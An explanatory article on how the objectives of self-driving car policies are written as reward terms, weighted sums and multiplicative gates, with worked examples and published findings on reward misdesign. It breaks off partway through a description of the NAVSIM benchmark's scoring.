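# How the objectives of self-driving cars are specified as goals and constraints

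## What does a driving policy have to be told?

In a self-driving car, software does the steering, accelerating and braking. It uses data from cameras and, in many designs, from radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) to work out where the road and the other road users are, and then chooses what the car does next. The car should reach its destination without hitting anyone, while keeping to the speed limit, staying in its lane and stopping at red lights. Human drivers balance these demands without writing them down, but engineers have to write down at least some of them in a form that a computer can score. What they write affects what the car does when two demands conflict.

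### Policies, trajectories and rewards

The policy is the part of the system that chooses the car's actions. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) defines a policy as a function that takes a state, which is the car's situation, and gives a probability for each action the car could take. A car that follows a policy traces a trajectory, which is its path and speed over time. The objective is the written statement of what the policy should achieve and avoid.

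One way to turn an objective into behaviour is reinforcement learning. The policy drives, usually in simulation, and receives a number after each step; a training algorithm then adjusts the policy so that it collects more. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, cover about 100 papers that do this in a single open-source simulator, CARLA. The number is the reward. Knox and colleagues write the score G of a trajectory τ as the sum of its rewards, where s stands for a state and a for an action:

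G(τ) = R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The score of a policy, J(π), is the average of G over the trajectories that the policy produces, so two policies can be compared by their values of J. Because J is an average, the penalty for a crash that happens on one trajectory in 100,000 is divided by 100,000 when it is counted in J.

*Beyond Policy Support* (2026), which describes a way of training policies on recorded driving, scores 3.2-second stretches of driving, each made up of 32 steps of a tenth of a second. Each step counts one per cent less than the one before, so the last counts about 73 per cent as much as the first. Reinforcement learning maximises reward, whereas engineers who work on planning and control usually minimise cost, which is reward with the sign reversed.

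### The usual terms

An objective for driving normally has several parts, or terms. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort them into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Each term needs a quantity that a computer can measure at every step. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) give some of the most explicit recent lists of reward terms. All three come from research on self-play, a kind of reinforcement learning in which many simulated cars learn by driving among one another.

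| Term | A measurable quantity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Metres travelled along the route to the destination | Abouelazm and colleagues |
| Speed | Whether the car is above the limit (a fixed penalty of 0.1 if so) | *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* |
| Lane keeping | Distance from the centre of the lane | *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* |
| Signals | Red lights run | *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* |
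| Collision avoidance | Time to collision: the seconds left before impact if nobody changes speed or direction | Abouelazm and colleagues |
| Comfort | Whether acceleration, forwards or sideways, exceeds 3 m/s² | *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* |

The quantity each reward term measures matters even before the terms are weighted against each other. For example, rewarding progress as distance travelled also rewards a car for driving away from its destination. Rewarding the car for reducing the straight-line distance to its destination fixes that, but roads bend, so Abouelazm and colleagues recommend measuring distance along the route.

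Collisions raise a similar problem, because the simplest penalty, one flat number, treats a bump at walking pace as being as bad as a crash at full speed. Two other formulas increase the penalty with speed v, in metres per second, regardless of whom the car hits. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* multiplies the penalty by 1 + 0.1v, so a collision at 10 m/s (36 km/h) is penalised twice as heavily as one at a standstill. A formula that Abouelazm and colleagues cite uses v² + 0.5 instead, which makes the penalty at 10 m/s 67 times the penalty at 1 m/s.

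The comfort term has a sharp threshold, with no penalty for braking at 2.9 m/s² and the full penalty at 3.1 m/s². An emergency stop needs much harder braking than either, so the comfort term can conflict with the collision term by penalising the braking needed to avoid a crash.

The table lists only the minimum. Knox and colleagues also name travel time, fuel, wear on the vehicle, passenger experience, and effects on people outside the car, such as pollution.

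### Where a written objective enters the system

The most obvious place to specify a driving policy's objective is in training. The chip company NVIDIA published a small but complete reward in a 2026 guide to AlpaGym, its open-source framework for training driving policies in simulation. Progress counts +1, a collision −10, leaving the road −5, and distance from a reference trajectory −0.01. The guide recommends starting with a simple reward like this and adding terms to address failures as they appear. The reward is used only before the car is on the road, so unless another part of the system also specifies the objective, the car has only the behavior it learned from the reward.

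A planner, by contrast, uses its objective while the car is moving. It generates several candidate trajectories, scores each one, and follows the best. *Driving is a Game* (2025) describes a planner that scores distance to other road users, progress and comfort, with a collision penalty of −1.5 and weights of 0.9 for progress and 0.15 for comfort. In tests on one set of hard scenarios, changing the weights made little difference, but deleting a term worsened performance, and deleting progress worsened it most. On a second benchmark, with more interaction between cars, deleting the collision terms did more harm than it had on the first. The choice of terms can therefore matter more than their exact weights, though how much more depends on the traffic in the test.

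The same method can be used with a trained policy. The policy proposes trajectories and a separate scorer picks one. But if every proposal is poor, the scorer can only pick a poor one, as Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*.

Some systems check a trajectory after the driving policy has chosen it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate validation layer on board its driverless taxis. This layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a backstop if one breaks a limit or risks a collision.

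Researchers also write objectives as benchmark scores to compare policies from different teams. In NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, a policy plans once from recorded sensor data, and the plan is then simulated for a few seconds. The first version's score combined collisions, staying on the drivable area, time to collision, progress and comfort. Yang and colleagues report that the second version added traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping, so the first version did not penalize running a red light. AlpaSim, NVIDIA's simulator, scores a policy by the average number of kilometres it drives between events, where an event is leaving the road or a close encounter with another road user. One variant counts only the encounters for which the car is responsible and leaves out those in which somebody runs into it from behind.

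Benchmark scores are sometimes used as training rewards. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) split the second NAVSIM score into groups of terms and used them as a reward. With the safety terms alone, the policy scored 72.0 out of 100; it avoided collisions well but made poor progress. Adding the progress term raised the score to 82.4, and then adding comfort raised it to 85.3. Results like these show that the training worked, but not that the formula describes good driving, because the same formula was used for both training and evaluation.

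The last place is the test before release, which judges the whole policy rather than a single trajectory. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company puts an improved version on the road only after using its safety framework to confirm "the absence of unreasonable risk". The company's 2026 post describes the decision about what risk is unreasonable as a mixture of quantitative evaluation and expert judgement.

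### What human driving supplies, and what it does not

Many current driving policies are end-to-end models, in which one neural network turns camera images and a route into a trajectory. Yang and colleagues describe two stages in training these models. In imitation learning, the network learns to reproduce recorded human driving. Post-training then refines it with another signal, often a reward.

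The written objective for imitation can be as short as one line, such as keeping the distance between the predicted path and the human path small. Much of the desired behavior then doesn't have to be specified. If the recorded drivers stopped at red lights and left courteous gaps, nobody has to define either one.

Closeness to a human path is a crude measure. Two trajectories can be equally far from the recorded one even if one is smooth and the other brakes and accelerates for no reason. Half a metre of error towards an empty verge counts the same as half a metre towards a cyclist. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a safety problem, since policies that learn by imitation fail to distinguish trajectories that merely look human from those that are safe. Errors also accumulate. A car that drifts slightly from the lane centre reaches positions that the recorded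 drivers were seldom in, so the data contain few examples of how to recover.

*Alpamayo-R1*, NVIDIA's 2025 paper on a driving model that also puts its reasons into words, shows what was left to write after a great deal of human data. The full dataset held 80,000 hours of driving from 25 countries. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) then adds a stage of reinforcement learning with three rewards. Another AI model grades the stated reasoning from 0 to 5. A rule-based check gives 1 if the trajectory matches the reasoning and 0 if it does not. The third reward concerns the trajectory itself:

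r = λ₁ · (squared distance from the human path) + λ₂ · (1 if there is a collision, otherwise 0) + λ₃ · (jerk)

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, each λ is a weight, and all three terms are penalties. The formula has no term for progress, speed limits or signals, so the human path has to represent all of them. As a result, if the recorded driver went round an obstacle, a policy that waits behind it scores lower, however sensible waiting was. Even choosing the examples requires a written standard. For the hand-labelled part of the data, NVIDIA's annotators first removed clips that showed illegal or unsafe driving.

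In 2026, NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* announced a larger model, Alpamayo 2 Super, which was also trained with reinforcement learning. It also announced a public challenge that measures how long a policy can drive without an incident that is its fault.

Waymo has published less detail. Its 2025 post describes reinforcement learning in simulation, with rewards and penalties, and a model called the Critic that flags poor driving in the fleet's records, based on safety, compliance with traffic law, smoothness and comfort. Waymo then generates better alternatives to the flagged behaviour and trains on those. Neither of the two posts gives the terms of the reward, their weights, or the level of risk that would block a release. Waymo used to rely heavily on data from human drivers, but its autonomous mileage now far exceeds its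 human-driven mileage. As the share of human data shrinks, the system's driving depends more on the standard the Critic applies.

Tesla makes the strongest case for learning the balance from people. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports on a post that Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's self-driving software, wrote after a conference talk in October 2025. His examples include whether to drive round a puddle and whether to briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. He argues that a network trained on human data picks up "values that are aligned with what humans value", which would be very hard to code by hand. But Tesla does not rely on imitation alone. Its release notes for version 14.3 of Full Self-Driving, which Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026) reproduces, list an upgraded reinforcement learning stage. That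 stage needs a reward, which the entry does not describe. The notes for a later version, on Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026), mention a reduction in "minor tailgating behaviors". Human drivers tailgate too, so to reduce it Tesla needs some standard besides recordings of human driving.

When a policy is trained without any human driving, the reward has to specify everything the policy should do. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) reports a policy that learned entirely from 1.6 billion km of simulated driving and led three benchmarks. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, which follows the same approach, penalises red-light violations, driving against the lane direction, speeding, reversing, harsh acceleration, jerk and elapsed time, and it rewards speed along the lane, closeness to the lane centre and arrival. NVIDIA's four-term reward could be so short because its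 policy had already learned from people. Even a long list of terms leaves gaps, as Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found when they showed that pure self-play can produce driving conventions that work well among the simulated cars but are incompatible with people. They addressed this by bringing human demonstrations back into the training.

### Four ways to combine the terms, and a stopped van

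Designers also have to combine the terms of an objective. They can weight each term and add the results, as NVIDIA's guide does. They can multiply the terms, so that a bad value on one shrinks the whole score. They can set a hard constraint, which excludes any trajectory that breaks it, however well that trajectory does on other terms. Or they can rank the terms, so that a lower one counts only when the higher ones don't settle the choice. Real objectives often mix these methods. *Beyond Policy Support* multiplies progress by factors for lane position, speed and comfort, subtracts some penalties, and replaces the result with −5 if the car crashes or strays more than half a metre off the drivable area.

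A simple hypothetical case with invented numbers makes the four ways easier to compare. A van has stopped in the car's lane, beside a solid centre line that drivers may not ordinarily cross. The policy has three options.

| Option | What the car does | Progress | Time over the line | Clearance to the van | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAIT | Stays behind the van | 0 m | 0 s | Does not pass | None |
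| SQUEEZE | Passes the van inside its own lane | 60 m | 0 s | 0.3 m | 1 in 10,000 |
| CROSS | Passes the van partly over the centre line | 50 m | 4 s | 1.2 m | 1 in 100,000 |

WAIT breaks no rule and carries no risk, but a car that always waits will be stuck behind an abandoned van until someone removes it. SQUEEZE gets furthest and stays within the line, but its collision risk is ten times that of CROSS. CROSS leaves four times as much room around the van as SQUEEZE, but breaks a traffic rule by crossing the line.

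## What do the weights in a weighted sum commit the designer to?

The usual way to combine the terms of a driving objective is to multiply each one by a weight and add the results. For a trajectory τ, the score is

G(τ) = w₁f₁(τ) + w₂f₂(τ) + … + wₖfₖ(τ)

Each f is a measured quantity, such as metres of progress or seconds on the wrong side of the road. Each w is the weight the designer gives it, negative for things the car should avoid. The terms are added into one total, so a large enough gain on one can make up for a loss on another. The ratio between two weights determines how much of one quantity offsets a unit of the other. If a metre of progress adds 0.1 point and a second over the centre line subtracts 0.5, one second over the line cancels five metres of progress. Only the ratios matter, since doubling every weight does not change the ranking of trajectories.

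### Exchange rates in a published reward

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving*, trained a policy with a reward of this kind in a simulator called MetaDrive. At each step the policy collects

R = 1.0 · d + 0.1 · (v / 80) − 1.0 · (y / lane width) + E

Here d is the distance gained along the lane since the last step, v is the speed in km/h, and y is the distance from the centre of the lane. The distance and speed terms count only if the car is going the right way. E is zero until the drive ends, when it becomes a bonus if the car has completed the route, or −40 if the car has crashed or left the road.

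MetaDrive measures distance in metres, so the −40 for a crash cancels 40 metres of progress. A crash reduces the score by more than that, because the drive stops and the car earns nothing on the rest of the route. With the same weight of −40, the car loses the bonus and about 540 points if it crashes with 500 metres to go, but the bonus and only about 50 points if it crashes with 10 metres to go.

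The effect of a weight also depends on the scale of its term. The planner in *Driving is a Game* maps progress to a range from 0 to 1 and scores comfort as either 0 or 1. If progress has a weight of 0.9 and comfort a weight of 0.15, a comfortable ride is worth one sixth of the greatest possible progress. If progress were measured in metres, the same weights would make a comfortable ride worth only a sixth of a metre of progress.

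### The stopped van as a weighted sum

Suppose the car behind the stopped van gains 0.1 points per metre of progress, loses 0.5 for each second over the line, and loses W times the chance of a collision. WAIT scores 0. SQUEEZE earns 6 points for its 60 metres and loses W/10,000. CROSS earns 5 points, loses 2 for its four seconds over the line, and loses W/100,000.

| W | WAIT | SQUEEZE | CROSS | Best option |
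|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 5 | 2.9 | SQUEEZE |
| 100,000 | 0 | −4 | 2 | CROSS |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | −94 | −7 | WAIT |

SQUEEZE and CROSS score the same when 6 − W/10,000 = 3 − W/100,000, which gives a W of about 33,000. CROSS falls to zero, the same score as WAIT, when W reaches 300,000. So the car squeezes past the van when W is below about 33,000, crosses the line when W is between that and 300,000, and waits when W is higher.

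These thresholds are hard to guess because a weight can look large and still be too low. At 0.1 point per metre, a W of 33,000 makes one collision as bad as losing 330 km of progress. A designer who sets W to 30,000 because it seems severe enough will have the car pass the van with 0.3 metres to spare.

The designer also cannot set the weights one at a time. With W at 50,000, the car crosses the line. Suppose the designer then raises the line penalty from 0.5 to 1.2 per second to discourage crossing. CROSS falls from 2.5 points to −0.3 while SQUEEZE stays at 1, so the car now chooses SQUEEZE, which has ten times the collision risk. Once the line penalty is above 1.1 per second, the car does not cross at any value of W.

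Choosing weights is hard partly because metres, seconds and collisions have no common unit. Knox and colleagues suggest using money. Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, and the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life. If a collision with the van always killed one person, the risk in CROSS would cost $116 and the risk in SQUEEZE $1,160, which people could compare with the value of the time saved. Most such collisions would not kill anyone, and somebody would still have to price fear, delay and broken traffic laws. But people can debate a price in dollars more easily than a W of 33,000.

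A weighted sum also assumes that every unit of a term is worth as much as the last, and measuring the terms in money would not fix this. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi service that drops every passenger halfway with one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. If the progress term is the fraction of the route covered, both services score the same, but the researchers would rather use the one that cancels.

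### Scoring a crash against staying parked

Knox and colleagues (2021; journal version 2023) worked out what the weights in published reward functions implied about crashes. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten closely, writing to the authors for details that the papers left out.

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" compares a drive in which the car does well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. The paper assumes that anyone with a stake in the matter would prefer the parked car. Both drives could be scored under nine of the ten reward functions it examines, and the crash scored higher under seven of those nine.

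For example, the reward in a 2019 paper by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, one of the seven, gives a car driving at 5 m/s about 5 points every tenth of a second and subtracts 10 for a collision. The car regains those 10 points in about two tenths of a second of driving at that speed.

The remaining two rewards put the drives in the right order, so the researchers measured how much crash risk those rewards allowed. Suppose that a fraction p of trips succeed and the rest end in a crash halfway. The average score for driving is then p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash). The indifference point is the value of p at which driving scores the same as staying parked:

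G(idle) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

With +10 for a successful trip, −90 for a crash and 0 for idling, this becomes

0 = 10p − 90(1 − p) = 100p − 90, so p = 0.9

At that point nine trips succeed for every one that ends in a crash. If the route is 1 km long, the car covers 9 km on the successful trips and half a kilometre on the failed one, or 9.5 km per collision. Under this reward, a car that crashes once every 10 km therefore scores better than a car that nobody uses. In general, the distance per collision is (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) times the length of the route.

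Penalising a car for standing still lowers the threshold further. If idling scores −5 instead of 0, p drops to 0.85 and the distance per collision to about 6 km. Such penalties are common because they get a learning policy moving. The reward from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system, was one of the two that passed the first test. It subtracted 0.1 point every tenth of a second, so a car that stayed parked until the two-minute limit scored −120.

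Knox and colleagues compared their results with rough estimates of how often people crash. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States and still be acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing video game, and the researchers say it should not be judged by road standards.

The indifference point is the crash rate above which parking the car would score better than driving. For these rewards, that rate was far higher than any road authority would accept. It does not predict how often a trained policy will crash, because every crash lowers the score and training therefore favors avoiding a crash when that means losing fewer points elsewhere.

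The formula can also be used to find the crash penalty that corresponds to a chosen crash rate. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* cites an average for US drivers of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. If success scores +10 and idling scores 0, a crash has to score about −8.3 million for driving a 1 km route at that crash rate to have the same expected score as idling.

At the van, a kilometre of progress earns 100 points, so the same standard needs a W of about 83 million. The car would then never pass, because one collision in 100,000 passes of 50 metres comes to one every 5,000 km, far more often than the standard allows. These odds are invented, but any single weight has to cover both the risk of a whole trip and the risk of each manoeuvre, and a value that suits one may not suit the other.

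### Would a realistic penalty stop the car from learning?

Large collision penalties can prevent a policy from learning to drive. Early in training, the policy drives badly and crashes often. If each crash subtracts millions of points, the policy scores best by staying still, so training steers it towards doing that. The car then gets no practice and never learns to drive well enough for moving to score higher.

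Knox and colleagues accept that a high crash penalty can deter a policy from driving, but they do not think the penalty should stay low permanently. Whether a given penalty deters crashes or driving itself depends on how well the policy drives at the time, but the acceptable level of risk on the road does not depend on the policy's skill. They suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves.

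They did not test either remedy on the rewards they reviewed, but listed this as future work. The first has since become easier to apply, because many policies now learn from recorded human driving before reinforcement learning begins. For a policy trained from scratch, the designer still has to decide how fast to raise the penalty.

### Eight checks, and the case against shaping terms

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for any reward or cost function, including the two comparisons. They treat failing some checks as proof of a fault and failing others as a warning.

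| Check | What to look for | If found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for a way of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | Fault |
| Preference order | People agree that one trajectory is better, but the other scores higher | Fault |
| Risk tolerance | The indifference point allows more crashes than people accept | Fault |
| Loopholes | Bad behaviour that earns more, such as circling to collect progress points | Fault |
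| Missing terms | An outcome that matters, such as passenger comfort, is not in the sum | Warning |
| Redundant terms | Two terms count the same damage, such as a crash penalty and a repair bill | Warning |
| Trial and error | The designer adjusted the reward until one algorithm did well | Warning |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the reward, the time step or the rules for ending a drive | Warning |

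Most of the 19 papers failed the check on shaping. A shaping term rewards a way of driving that the designer expects to help, instead of the result they want. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the papers used at least one. Examples include points for staying near the lane centre, overtaking and keeping away from other vehicles, and penalties for changing lanes or turning the steering wheel.

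Shaping terms are popular because feedback in driving is slow. A car may drive for twenty minutes before it arrives, and a learning algorithm cannot easily tell which of the car's thousands of actions helped. A small reward for staying in the lane gives the algorithm feedback at every step.

A term that encourages a usually helpful habit still applies when that habit is the wrong thing to do. A penalty for changing lanes also applies when the car moves over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. A reward for lane-centring falls when the car leaves extra space beside a stopped van. In the reward used by Li and colleagues, being half a lane off centre subtracts as much at each step as half a metre of progress adds. Jaritz and colleagues, in one of the few papers to discuss the problem, reported in 2018 that their racing car did not take the best line through bends, partly because "the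 car will always try to remain in the track center".

A term for fuel cost could also discourage a car from accelerating out of danger, but Knox and colleagues distinguish it from lane-centring because people want to save fuel. If the weight on fuel is right, it will be tiny next to the weight on a collision, and any trade between the two will leave people better off overall. Nobody wants lane-centring for its own sake, so a policy that gets more of it by giving up safety or progress makes things worse.

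Whether a term counts as shaping or as part of the driving objective is partly a matter of judgement, as the researchers acknowledge. They count penalties for overlapping the oncoming lane as shaping, yet also list obeying the law as something a driving objective should measure. In the van example, where the centre line is solid, the same penalty could count as either.

One known way to shape a reward safely is to give every situation a value and have the shaping term reward only the change in value from one step to the next. Over a whole drive these changes add up to the last value minus the first, whatever the car did in between, so driving in circles earns nothing from shaping. If every possible ending has the same value, the best policy is the same with or without the shaping. None of the eight closely examined papers with shaping terms offered such a guarantee or identified which of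 its terms were shaping.

### What later reviews and rewards show

By 2024 some rewards penalised near misses as well as collisions, or made the penalty depend on whom the car hit, according to a review by Abouelazm and colleagues. But designers still chose collision penalties by hand, and the size of a penalty meant little except in relation to the other terms. Nine of the reviewed papers had no comfort term. Two others penalised hard braking, which can work against safety. The review repeats Knox and colleagues' warning that a car may score higher by hitting an obstacle than by waiting behind it, but does not redo the calculation for newer rewards.

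Delavari and colleagues (2025) list infrequent rewards and the lack of safety guarantees among the field's persistent problems. Designers use shaping because rewards are infrequent.

The 2026 reward of Li and colleagues also fails the crash-versus-idle test, the fault that Knox and colleagues described in 2021. It gives a score of 0 to a car parked in the centre of its lane, and a score above 0 to a car that keeps to its lane and crashes after more than 40 metres. The paper is about learning from less data, in simulation, and does not offer its reward as a standard for public roads.

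### Choosing the weights after training

So far the designer has had to fix the weights before training and retrain if they turn out to be wrong. Reward conditioning removes that need by changing the weights from one drive to the next during training and giving them to the policy as an input, along with its view of the road. The policy learns to drive well under many sets of weights, and someone can choose among them after training.

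Gigaflow, which Apple researchers describe in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, does this at very large scale. Its reward combines the usual terms, including a penalty for running red lights. One neural network with six million parameters controls all the simulated road users, including trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, but each gets its own random weights. So some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a rare few drive against the traffic.

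In this simulation, each car's policy receives that car's own weights but not those of other cars, so it has to learn to handle a car approaching the junction whether that car's weight on red lights is high or low. Random weights thus give the designer a choice of driving styles and the policy more varied traffic to learn from.

A designer can change the driving style after training by changing the weights, W, that the policy takes as input. When the Apple researchers lowered the weight on red lights, the policy became more likely to run them to reach its other goals. A conditioned policy that meets the van could squeeze past, cross the line or wait, depending on W.

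The researchers also ran the simulation with weights that put safety first for every road user. Cars averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, or 17.5 years of continuous driving. That is over three times the distance that US drivers average between police-reported crashes, but the comparison favors the policy because the other simulated traffic was driving just as carefully and the policy received the positions of nearby road users without having to find them in camera images.

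Gigaflow's policy led three benchmarks whose scores use quite different weights. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* points out that the CARLA benchmark penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, whereas nuPlan, which is based on recorded city driving, ignores red lights and strongly rewards progress. A high score on either one shows agreement with its designers' weights as well as skill.

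Several groups adopted the method in 2026. *TerraTransfer* draws each weight at random from a fixed range and describes the result as a continuum of driver preferences. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* uses a conditioned policy to teach a second policy that drives from images. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, from the University of Tartu, reports that conditioning produced the intended range of driving styles, although the policies fell short of Gigaflow's results.

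*CounterPlay* (2026) uses conditioning to learn from failures. It returns the simulator to a moment before the failure and reruns the same policy, changing only the weights that affect style. Every attempt uses the same random numbers, so a better outcome is less likely to be luck. If a cautious setting avoids a crash that happened under the original one, that shows the policy already had the skill to avoid it.

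### Does changing a weight change the driving?

A weight sets the rate at which the objective trades one term against another, but its effect on behaviour is less direct. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, which introduced the BehaviorBench benchmark, measured this effect by training one conditioned policy and defining three styles for it.

| Setting | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
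| Speed above which a penalty applies | 45 m/s | 20 m/s | 10 m/s |
| Collision weight | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |
| Comfort weight | 0 | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Time to collision below which a penalty applies | 1 s | 3 s | 8 s |

The aggressive style had the most collisions, as intended. But the cautious style, which had the highest comfort weight, gave a less comfortable ride than the normal one. Its low speed limit made the car slow down often, and the car constantly adjusted its speed to keep a long safety margin. The comfort weight was too small to offset these effects.

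The researchers then changed one setting of the normal style at a time. Cutting the collision weight to a tenth raised the share of drives with an at-fault collision by about a third, from 3.7 to 4.9 per cent. Removing the comfort term raised comfort violations from 0.6 to 5.1 per drive and made the car faster. Reducing the weight on lane alignment by about 98 per cent had no clear effect, apparently because the other terms already kept the car pointing along its lane.

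Most settings mainly affected the behaviour they were meant to affect, so a designer can use them as controls, but only testing can reveal how large the effects are. Conditioning makes these tests easy because nobody has to retrain the policy between them. The designer still has to decide which setting is right, and someone has to choose the ranges from which training draws the weights. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* describes this as a shift from designing the reward to searching for a good distribution of weights.

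### Simple and complex rewards in unfamiliar traffic

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* tested whether adding terms for what a short reward may leave out produces a better driver. It compared two policies that had identical networks and differed only in their rewards. The reward weights stayed fixed throughout training.

| Term | Simple reward | Complex reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | +1 | +1 |
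| Collision at speed v (m/s) | −(0.5 + 0.1v) | −(3 + 0.1v) |
| Leaving the road | −0.5 | −3 |
| Each comfort violation, per tenth of a second | 0 | −0.05 |
| Weight on lane alignment | 0 | 0.025 |
| Weight on lane-centring | 0 | 0.0038 |
| Weight on moving along the lane | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Weight on reversing (penalty) | 0 | 0.005 |
| Weight on time spent moving (penalty) | 0 | 0.000025 |

Both rewards pass the crash-versus-idle test because the car earns its main reward on arrival and gets little or nothing for covering half the route. But their indifference points are low. For a collision at 10 m/s, they are two route lengths per collision for the simple reward and about four and a half for the complex one.

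The complex reward also penalizes emergency braking. Stopping from 10 m/s at 8 m/s² takes 1.25 seconds and loses about 0.6 points for comfort violations, not counting jerk. A collision loses 4 points, plus the point for arriving. Braking therefore scores better only if the chance of a collision without it is above roughly one in eight. The weights imply this threshold, though a designer is unlikely to have chosen it deliberately.

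Each policy trained by self-play for 100 billion steps. The researchers then tested it in traffic made up of self-play policies, as in training, and in traffic that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula in which each car keeps to its lane and adjusts its speed to the car ahead. With the simple reward, the policy hardly ever caused a collision in self-play traffic, but its collision rate was about ten times higher among the Intelligent Driver Model cars. More training did not steadily reduce that rate. The gap between the two kinds of traffic was larger with the complex reward.

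The extra terms describe how the car itself should drive, not how other people drive, and the policy had encountered only one kind of driver. With the simple reward, the policy also did worse in unfamiliar traffic. On 1,000 difficult scenarios, it caused a collision in 0.5 per cent of drives in familiar traffic, 4 per cent among cars controlled by a formula, and 21 per cent among cars replaying recorded human trajectories. The last figure overstates the problem, because a replayed car cannot brake or swerve to avoid a collision.

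*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* credits Gigaflow's random weights with narrowing this gap, but notes that this took an enormous amount of training. The paper's own conditioned policy trained for about a tenth as many steps as Gigaflow's. When driving in the normal style among formula-driven cars, it caused collisions in 3.7 per cent of drives, hardly better than the 4 per cent for the policy trained on the simple reward. The comparison is loose because the two policies control the car in different ways, but it gives no sign that random weights are enough at that scale of training.

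The simple reward had no comfort or lane terms, and the policy trained on it scored about 28 out of 100 for comfort among formula-driven cars, compared with about 91 for a rule-based planner called PDM. The researchers combined the policy with PDM rather than adding terms to the reward. PDM drove until every trajectory it proposed would crash, leave the road or make no progress. The trained policy then suggested eight actions, and the system picked one using a separate score that included comfort and lane position. This combination averaged 57 out of 100 on the difficult scenarios, compared with 45 for the trained policy alone and 24 for PDM alone.

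## What changes when penalties multiply the score?

In a weighted sum, a penalty subtracts the same number of points from every trajectory, and enough progress can earn them back. Some designers multiply instead. They start from a base score B, such as the share of the route the car has covered, and multiply it by one factor for each rule:

S(τ) = g₁(τ) · g₂(τ) · … · gₘ(τ) · B(τ)

A factor equals 1 when the trajectory keeps the factor's rule. If the trajectory breaks the rule, a gate falls to 0 and makes the whole score 0, however high B is, so the designer doesn't have to find a weight large enough to outweigh progress. A soft factor falls to a value between 0 and 1 instead. For example, a factor of 0.5 halves the score.

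### The stopped van with gates and soft factors

For the car behind the stopped van, let B be the progress in metres divided by 60. Before any factors apply, WAIT scores 0, SQUEEZE scores 1 and CROSS scores 0.83.

| Factors | WAIT | SQUEEZE | CROSS | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate on the solid line | 0 | 1 | 0 | SQUEEZE |
| Gates on the line and on 1 m of clearance | 0 | 0 | 0 | Three-way tie |
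| Soft factor of 0.5 on the line, gate on clearance | 0 | 0 | 0.42 | CROSS |

The gate on the line rules out CROSS, so the car squeezes past the van with 0.3 metres to spare. Adding a second gate that requires a metre of clearance rules out SQUEEZE as well. WAIT breaks neither rule but makes no progress, so all three options score 0. The planner's choice then depends on something outside the objective, such as which option comes first in its code.

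Replacing the line gate with a soft factor of 0.5 breaks the tie in favour of CROSS. As long as the clearance gate stays, the size of that factor doesn't affect the choice, because the other two options score 0 and even a factor of 0.01 would keep CROSS above them. The size matters once another option scores above 0. If the designer also softened the clearance rule, to a factor c, CROSS would win only if c were below 0.42. Soft factors therefore also set exchange rates between rules, expressed as proportions instead of points.

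None of these factors covers the risk of a collision. Suppose the designer adds a gate that falls to 0 if the car crashes. SQUEEZE crashes once in 10,000 passes, so its average score drops from 1 to 0.9999. CROSS has a tenth of that risk and its average drops by less than 0.00001, so the difference in risk hardly affects the scores. In a weighted sum, the designer can make the collision weight as large as they like, but a gate can't remove more than the score the trajectory would otherwise get. It therefore removes the whole score when a crash occurs in the simulation, but very little for a small chance of one.

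### How NAVSIM combines gates with an average

The NAVSIM benchmark multiplies a weighted average by gates. Its first version uses the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS). According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), PDMS has one gate for at-fault collisions and one for leaving the drivable area. The average combines time to collision and progress, each with a weight of 5, and comfort, with a weight of 2.

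Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe the second version. Its Extended PDM Score, or EPDMS, has four gates:

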